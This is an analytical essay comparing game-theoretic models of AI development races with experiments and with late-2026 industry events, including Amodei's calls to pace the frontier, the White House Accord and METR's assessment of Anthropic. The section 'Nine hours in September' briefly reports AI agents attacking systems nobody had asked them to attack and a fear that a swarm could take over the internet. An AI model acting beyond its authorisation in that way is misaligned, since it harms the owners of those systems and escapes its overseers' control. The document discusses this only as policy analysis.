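When d is 0.30, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 0.8 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both paced. At 0.35, each wants to race only if the other paces. At 0.45, neither wants to race, whatever the other does. The first change comes at d = 1/3, where racing and pacing are equally good against a rival that races (2(1 − 2d) = 1 − d). The second comes at d = 0.4, where they are equally good against a rival that paces (5(1 − d) = 3).

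The probability of disaster is 60 per cent in the first game, 35 per cent in the second if one developer races and the other paces, and zero in the third. A more dangerous technology therefore leads to a safer outcome, provided both developers know how dangerous it is. If d is really 0.45 but both believe it is 0.30, both race and the probability of disaster is 90 per cent.

The size of the prize matters as much. If a lone racer gets 4(1 − d) instead of 5(1 − d), the payoff from racing alone at d = 0.30 is only 2.8. Each developer now wants to match the other, as in the stag hunt, so mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing.

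### Cutting corners to finish first

A lot of later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). (Stuart Armstrong is not the Armstrong who worked with Green.) Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, who wins depends more on differences in capability than on differences in safety.

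Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same s and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

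s = μ/(2e),

or 1 if μ/(2e) is more than 1.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team's lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety s, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is higher than that. If the teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

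In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability, and its safety level is c/(1 + e), again up to 1. These are the probabilities of disaster for two teams, in per cent, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| μ | e | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |

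In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Teams that learn they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, cut corners on safety. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. When teams know only their own capability, it comes from races in which every team is weak, because a strong team wins without taking risks. As μ grows, races in which every team is weak become rare faster than close races do, so private knowledge is usually safer than public knowledge. But public knowledge can be safer when enmity and μ are both low, as in the third row.

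Raising μ or lowering e reduces the danger in all three cases. Adding teams usually increases it. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing take full precautions, while five have a 60 per cent chance of disaster. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

The teams in this model decide once and can't react to each other. The result about the dangers of information therefore applies to knowing who is ahead, not to checking that a rival has slowed down as promised.

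### Developers who copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that developers reason their way to an equilibrium. It simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, a setup close to Nash's mass-action interpretation of equilibrium.

A race takes W rounds. The faster developer earns a benefit b in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize B. Developers who tie share these rewards. Safe work costs a little each round. Unsafe work is free and s times as fast (s is now a speed), but a developer who is always unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out its earnings. In each round, someone may also detect the unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing. The population contains developers who are always safe, developers who are always unsafe, and developers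 who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

When the prize is close, it outweighs everything the developers earn along the way. Two safe developers then average B/2W a round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and average sB/2W, multiplied by the 1 − p_r chance of keeping it. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p_r)sB/W a round, and leaves the safe one with almost nothing. If an opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety pays better only when 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), which rearranges to

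p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off working safely but copying leads the population to unsafe work. Above 78 per cent, the population becomes safe without regulation. Below 33 per cent, in the innovation zone, unsafe work is common and better for the developers, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there could do harm. That warning depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average earnings. Counting harm to everyone else would shrink the innovation zone.

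When the prize is distant, earnings in each round matter more than winning, and unsafe developers become rare if either detection or setbacks are likely enough. Under some of these conditions, developers are more cautious than is best for them as a group.

Copying also determines which equilibrium the population reaches. Even with a 90 per cent chance of a setback, two unsafe developers are in equilibrium if only the prize matters, because a developer who switched to safety would certainly lose the race. Copying still leads the simulated population to safety. A real race between a few companies or two governments offers far fewer examples to copy.

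### Firms that can slow down and speed up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1.

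A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. It would permanently end both firms' profits, and it arrives at a hazard rate λ, which can rise with the distance above the threshold. A constant rate of 0.1 means a chance of about 10 per cent in each unit of time. Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns exp(αA − βA′), so its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance by the same amount.

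Let g be 0.5, α − β be 0.2 and the hazard rate be constant, and start both firms level on the threshold. If they pace, they rise with the threshold and their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If both race, their profits grow at 0.2 but end at rate λ. With a discount rate of r, the two plans are worth

1/(r − 0.1) for pacing and 1/(r − 0.2 + λ) for racing.

Pacing pays more when λ is above 0.1, whatever the discount rate.

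Unlike cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, pacing is also an equilibrium here whenever its payoff is at least as high as that of racing, because each firm sees at once if the other speeds up and can race in reply. When λ is below 0.1, the threat of racing in reply cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either firm does better by racing whatever its rival does.

Racing doesn't stop being an equilibrium at the same point. The general cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, so β affects only the lower one. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the regions are:

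| Hazard rate | Both firms pace | Both firms race |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 0.3 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

The table covers only strategies that depend on the current capabilities and threshold. Both remain possible in the middle region because the danger depends on the more capable firm. If two firms are level and one slows down while the other keeps racing, disaster is as likely as before and the slower firm falls behind. Above 0.3, a firm with a small lead gains by pacing for a while, even against a rival that never slows, because the danger does not arise until the rival catches up.

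If r is 0.3 and λ is 0.2, there is also a third equilibrium, in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Allowing strategies that depend on past behaviour adds possible outcomes, as the folk theorem would suggest.

Pacing also has to start early enough. With the same numbers, two tied firms that are already above the threshold should pause until safety catches up only if they are within about 0.8 units of it, which means a wait of up to about 1.6 units of time. If they are further above it, both prefer to keep racing and accept the risk, which is also what the pacing strategy prescribes.

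### When rivals can't see each other's progress

Developers usually have unreleased internal models. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a firm's new capability stays hidden for a time L, after which the firm deploys it and it starts to create profits and danger. A firm that races secretly can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing too.

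In the example with r at 0.3 and λ at 0.2, pacing can hold only if the lag is at most about 2.9 units of time. If λ is 0.15, the limit falls to 1.3. One unit is the time a racing firm needs to multiply its own profits by about 1.8 if its rival stands still. Nobody has an estimate of how many months that takes, so these limits can't be converted into months. Pacing can hold at any lag if λ is 0.3 or higher, but it can't hold at all if λ is below 0.1. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. The paper suggests that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

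An earlier model by the same pair, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats danger differently. The danger comes only from developing a technology further, not from having it, and a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with no competitor still advancing, will stop too.

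If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When detection is imperfect, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the firms distrust each other enough, that is, if each thinks it likely enough that its rival is a type that never stops. Faster detection usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can initially make things worse, because a firm then does better by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping first.

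### More developers and bigger prizes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how long an AI race would last. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

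Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then asks what would make labs go that fast. Labs might be impatient, they might ignore the danger they create for each other, or they might be competing for commercial leadership. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses can account for only 0.0075 of the reduction that labs forgo, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership.

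The strength of the contest is therefore set to whatever value makes the model produce the assumed speed, and no one has measured it. No value would produce that speed if the period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe were below about 12 per cent. Removing the contest before the other factors closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 69 per cent if the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, and both shares are lower when averaged over the possible orders of removal.

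In this model, each lab is more eager to race when there are more labs. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real open-source releases come late and leave some research private.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all mental work.) Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on which side of that critical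 size the market is on.

This Bueno de Mesquita is Ethan, dean of the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). Bruce Bueno de Mesquita wrote the forecasting programs for negotiations, and his forecasting record is not evidence for or against this model.

### Three arguments that disagree

Recent papers use similar games to argue that racing is unavoidable, that a moratorium could suit both sides, and that racing is against everyone's interests.

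Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues for the first. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, deployment costs 10, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each side 200. The first to deploy expects

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60.

The other side expects −100, since it suffers the same disaster without a chance at the prize. Deploying first is therefore better by 40. If the loss from disaster were 2,000, the first to deploy would expect −960 and the other side −1,000, so the difference would still be 40. Because the harm is the same for both sides, increasing it doesn't deter either from deploying. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which developers deploy despite an expected loss.

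The arithmetic is right, but it compares deploying with letting a rival deploy. If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −60. Tan leaves this out, arguing that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. In the paper's own comparison with nuclear weapons, a side that waits gets roughly 0, so a worse disaster does deter a first strike. With the numbers above and a payoff of 0 for waiting, deploying would make sense only if AGI were worth more than 220.

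The argument also assumes that a rival's AGI would be exactly as dangerous as one's own. If a developer thinks its own is even slightly safer, the prospect of a worse disaster makes it keener to go first. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and the developer puts its own chance of success at 50 per cent and its rival's at 46. The prize needed to justify deploying first then falls from 20 to 4.

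The small race at the start of the section can reproduce this result if the second racer adds no risk. In the original version, a second racer doubled the risk, so a developer could make disaster less likely by holding back. Without that added risk, each developer gets a payoff of 2(1 − d) when both race, which always beats the 1 − d from pacing against a racer. Both racing is then an equilibrium however large d is, but above d = 0.4, both pacing is an equilibrium too. At those higher risks, a shared disaster is enough to make the race stable, but the race is inevitable only if we also assume that the rival won't wait.

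Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue the opposite, using a model of two states developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Each state can race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the AI, while pausing carries no such risk. The other inputs are the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage W (1 means that the loser gets nothing), the technological uncertainty σ, and the harm from losing control, C. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

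For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas give these limits:

| W | σ | Both pausing is stable if C is above | Both racing is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two limits, the states are in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If one state is ahead, the cautious state may pause while the other races. With W at 1, σ at 0.1, a capability gap of 0.2 and C at 2.5, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races to catch up. Two equally capable states with the same C could both pause.

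A moratorium is possible in this model because a pausing state can lower the risk and its rival might pause too. The result also depends on the size of the risk, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15 per cent, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. They also note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk, the limits in the first row become 2.9 and 5.2, so at C = 2 a stable pause becomes a certain race. When both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, and does so safely.

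In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, the argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and changes the payoffs in two steps:

| | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

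The first change makes a mutual race worse but leaves racing dominant, since 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. Only the second change stops racing from being dominant. The argument for the second change is that a small lead may not be enough to overpower a rival, who could steal the leading model or copy its methods.

But in the last row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as rankings, and the table leaves out much of their argument. They argue that a state can make its rival less likely to race by holding back, and can also influence the rival through cooperation or deterrence. They add that human extinction may be worse than a rival's dominance. If so, a mutual race could be worth less than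 0, and racing would no longer be the best response to a rival that races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) restates the case without a formal game, stressing the risks of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the AI.

The three conclusions differ mainly because of what each argument assumes will happen if one side holds back:

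| Argument | If one side holds back | If disaster gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is unavoidable | Its rival deploys anyway, at the same risk | Nothing changes |
| A moratorium could suit both | Its rival may pause too, and a cautious winner causes no disaster | Pausing becomes stable, and later dominant |
| Racing is against everyone's interests | Its rival becomes less likely to race | Racing stays dominant until a mutual race is worse than losing |

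### Which results carry over

Some direction-of-change predictions hold in most of these models:

- Developers race less when neglecting safety gains them less speed. This follows from a higher μ in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lower s in the one by Han and colleagues, and faster safety progress in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.
- A smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier, whether it comes from lower enmity, a shared prize or a weaker commercial contest. The September model by Fudenberg and Koh has no single prize, and there a larger β, the harm a rival's progress does, makes pacing easier to sustain if progress is visible. Both firms then gain less from advancing together.
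- More developers usually mean more danger. The exceptions are teams that know only their own capability when skill matters a great deal, and labs that share every finding.
- Restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can quickly detect a return to racing, apart from the temptation to let the other side stop first.

The direction of other predictions depends on the assumptions. The prospect of a worse disaster discourages racing in the small game and the moratorium model, has no effect in Tan's basic model, and encourages racing among developers who think they are safer than their rivals. Better knowledge of who is ahead can raise or lower the danger, and so can more resources for each firm. If one developer holds back, a rival might hold back too, slow down a little, or race to take advantage.

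Predicting whether two particular companies will race requires knowing both the direction of each effect and where the companies fall relative to cutoffs such as d = 0.4, λ = 0.1 or C = 1.6. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real developer. The models can still help with designing an agreement. For example, a shorter lag before rivals see each other's progress widens the range of hazards at which pacing can hold, and a designer can use this result without knowing the exact hazard.

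Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent papers would be. Roussel and colleagues borrow the trade-off between capability and safety from the 2013 model. Dung co-wrote both the Roussel paper and the case against racing, and Fudenberg and Koh wrote two of the others. The models also all assume that developers weigh expected gains against expected losses. If that assumption is wrong, the models could all be wrong in the same direction.

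## AI race models compared with how people and companies behave

In several AI race models, developers become more careful when unsafe work is more likely to make them lose everything. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people do the same. Han also co-wrote the model in which developers copy success, and the experiment turns that kind of race into a two-player game.

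### A race between volunteers

Each participant ran an imaginary company that was competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both companies chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. Safe work moved a company forward one step and unsafe work one and a half. Unsafe work also earned more points in the round itself:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
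|---|---|---|
| **Company works safely** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Company works unsafely** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone further won 100 points, and tied companies split the points. A company that won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

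In a nine-round race, two companies that always work safely get 59 points each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. If both always work unsafely, each has 68 points before any setback. Allowing for setbacks, the average is 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent.

Constant risk-taking is therefore a bad idea in the 90 per cent group. But a company whose rival always works safely needs only one unsafe round to win. It would then have 110.4 points and, even in the 90 per cent group, only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, for an average of about 99 points. A little risk-taking against a safe rival is worthwhile in every group.

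Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in May 2024. They expected people to work safely more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a separate gambling task, to affect how often they made unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, and unsafe choices were almost exactly as common at 60 per cent as at 90 per cent. They were more common in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later.

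Equilibrium reasoning predicted behaviour badly here. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria of a simplified game with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. In equilibrium, everyone works unsafely throughout at 10 and 60 per cent, and everyone works safely throughout at 90. The predicted behaviour therefore switches completely between 60 and 90 per cent, but those two groups behaved alike. The prediction may have failed partly because the game was simplified, since real players could do things the four strategies leave out, such as taking one risk and then stopping.

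### How much weight exploratory results can bear

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to work unsafely if their rival had just done so. In the simplest analysis that included the rival's last move, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one.

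The evidence about the effect of falling behind is much weaker, although the paper's title refers to it. Four versions of the main analysis include a player's position in the race, and being behind is associated with significantly more unsafe choices in only one of them (p = 0.048). That result applies to rounds after both players had worked safely. In the two simpler versions, people who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to work unsafely. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effects of the rival's last move and of race position both narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

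An exploratory result comes from searching data without deciding beforehand what to test. If someone tests 20 patterns that don't exist, on average one will pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. A p-value of 0.048 in one version out of four is therefore little more than a reason to run another experiment. The link with the rival's last move is better supported, with a p-value of 0.002 or lower in all four versions. It also fits earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which many people copy what the other player did.

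Even that link is only an association, because the two players were reacting to each other from the first round and the analysis can't isolate the effect of one move. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people act less safely. A setback hurt only the company that suffered it, while most of the race models are about disasters that rivals share.

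Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever of the four strategies earns more. They picked the strategies after seeing the patterns in the data, and adjusted how strongly earnings affect copying until the simulation matched the unsafe choices in the three groups as closely as possible. A good match is therefore much weaker evidence for the model than if they had made these choices before seeing the data. To test the model further, researchers could keep the settings fixed and predict the share of unsafe choices in a group nobody had yet observed, such as one with a maximum risk of 30 per cent.

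The 10 per cent group was close to such a test. After the first results, an updated version of the model implied that differences would be clearer at lower levels of risk, so the researchers added the group to check this. The model correctly predicted the direction of change, but almost any theory would predict that people take more risks when the danger is lower.

### Acting out an AI race

Green's role-players forecast real disputes well without anyone assigning payoffs, which is a reason to take role-playing about AI seriously. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early game in which players took roles such as chief executive or AI lab head at Alphabet or Tencent. They moved along a tree of possible technologies, competed for scarce research inputs and developed products. The game also kept a running measure, called "world chaos", of side effects such as AI hype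 distracting governments from inequality or climate change.

The best-known exercise is Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018 as a free-form scenario and became a more structured game the next year. Its players represent the United States, China and developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years.

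In their account, races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and good outcomes usually needed cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Race models with several equilibria give similar results, but the game's rules did not force players to reason as those models assume. Players often reached international agreements that later came under strain, and governments kept dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI while developers worked on the next.

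The AI Futures Project, whose worked example Gan used, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In one of the scenario's two endings, the leading American company keeps racing, and in the other it slows down. The exercises helped the writers imagine how each ending could happen, not predict which one will.

The AI exercises have not produced tested forecasts of the kind Green collected. The people who run them mostly report recurring themes instead of choices from a fixed list, and a theme such as "agreements come under strain" is hard to prove wrong. The designers also decide how quickly the technology advances and what a disaster looks like, which may determine much of the outcome. Many of the games' events involve AI systems more advanced than any that exist, so nobody can yet check the results against what really happens.

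The SIGMA war games were more informative because they addressed a narrower question, whether North Vietnam would give in to bombing. An AI exercise could also address a narrow question. In August 2026, for example, organisers could have had players act as the heads of the main AI companies after a serious safety incident, and recorded who called for a slowdown, who agreed and who delayed a training run. By December they could have compared the results with what the companies did.

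### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

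He proposed three steps for pacing AI development, which he stressed did not mean stopping it. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

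Parts of the essay resemble the race models. Amodei wanted evaluators mainly so that outsiders could verify a promise to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, quicker detection generally makes restraint easier to sustain. Amodei also argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level similarly depends on its lead.

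*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three other AI developers agreed with the essay over the next nine hours. About an hour after it appeared, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening. In an interview released the same day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

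The agreement had limits. Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators and that companies did not have to wait for a new law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But he expected progress to remain rapid, only slower than it could have been. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call for a slowdown was an election stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies that helped shape them.

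### From statements to restraint

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact. The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent.

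An agreement about audits doesn't require anyone to slow down. The best public measurement of how fast a developer was progressing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

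Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimated speedup as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

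Nearly all the progress this estimate measures came before Amodei's call, so it isn't evidence that he was insincere, although it is sometimes cited that way. METR's visit ran from 12 August to 29 October, and the 1.9 figure describes progress since October 2025. Models that appeared in October had also been in preparation for months. The estimate shows how fast Anthropic was moving when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A similar assessment a year later would be a much better test of whether the company slowed down.

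The strongest evidence of restraint came on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and listed steps Anthropic had already taken. Embedded evaluators, for example, had started work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had paused some model launches and would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

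Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by then.

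Suppose the delay stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks, and progress then continued at 1.9 times the earlier pace. Over the whole year, the company would still advance at 1.9 × 46/52, or about 1.7 times the earlier pace. The direct effect is probably smaller, because work on existing models did not stop. But the effect could also grow, because a delayed model cannot help with research on the next one until later.

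The evidence for the delay is Amodei's own account, and outsiders can't easily check what the original schedule was or whether the run would have been delayed anyway. Embedded evaluators could settle this if they are free to publish what they find.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf doubts that evaluators invited in by AI companies will be much of a check on them. He points out that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Invited evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. If AI companies pay far more than evaluators earn, Karpf expects the evaluators to end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

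METR's first reports contain evidence for both sides. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and published conclusions the company may not have liked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR was able to disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers still can't check its main estimate.

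### Three explanations for the same autumn

If the companies are in a simple prisoner's dilemma, each will race no matter what it expects the others to do. Their leaders can still praise a slowdown, because praise doesn't slow their own company and might persuade a rival to slow down. They can also sign a pact that has no penalties. But no company would accept a real disadvantage while its rivals are free to continue.

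Alternatively, racing and pacing might both be equilibria. Companies would then race mainly because each expects the others to, and a frightening incident followed by a public call could change everyone's expectations at once. The rush of endorsements on 12 September and Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators look a little like that. But the same model would also have fit if everyone had ignored Amodei, since continued racing is also an equilibrium, so its fit with events is only weak evidence for it.

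A third possibility is that the calls were commercial strategy. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his company's ambitions. He says the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead at the time, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic sold shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

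Amodei himself says that responsible behaviour brings commercial advantages. In the November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. If he is right, a self-interested company would do many of the same things as a sincere one.

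Here is how each explanation fits the main events:

| Event | Prisoner's dilemma | Several equilibria | Commercial strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals endorse the call | Fits, since words are free | Fits, if expectations are changing | Fits, if a crackdown seems likely |
| Voluntary Accord without penalties | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic's fast progress up to October | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Six-week training delay | Doesn't fit, if the delay is costly | Fits | Fits, if the benefits to the company exceed the cost |

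Only the delay helps distinguish between the explanations. It is evidence against the simple prisoner's dilemma to the extent that Anthropic gave something up by delaying. That is uncertain, because better security protects the company's most valuable property and a well-aligned model is easier to sell. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

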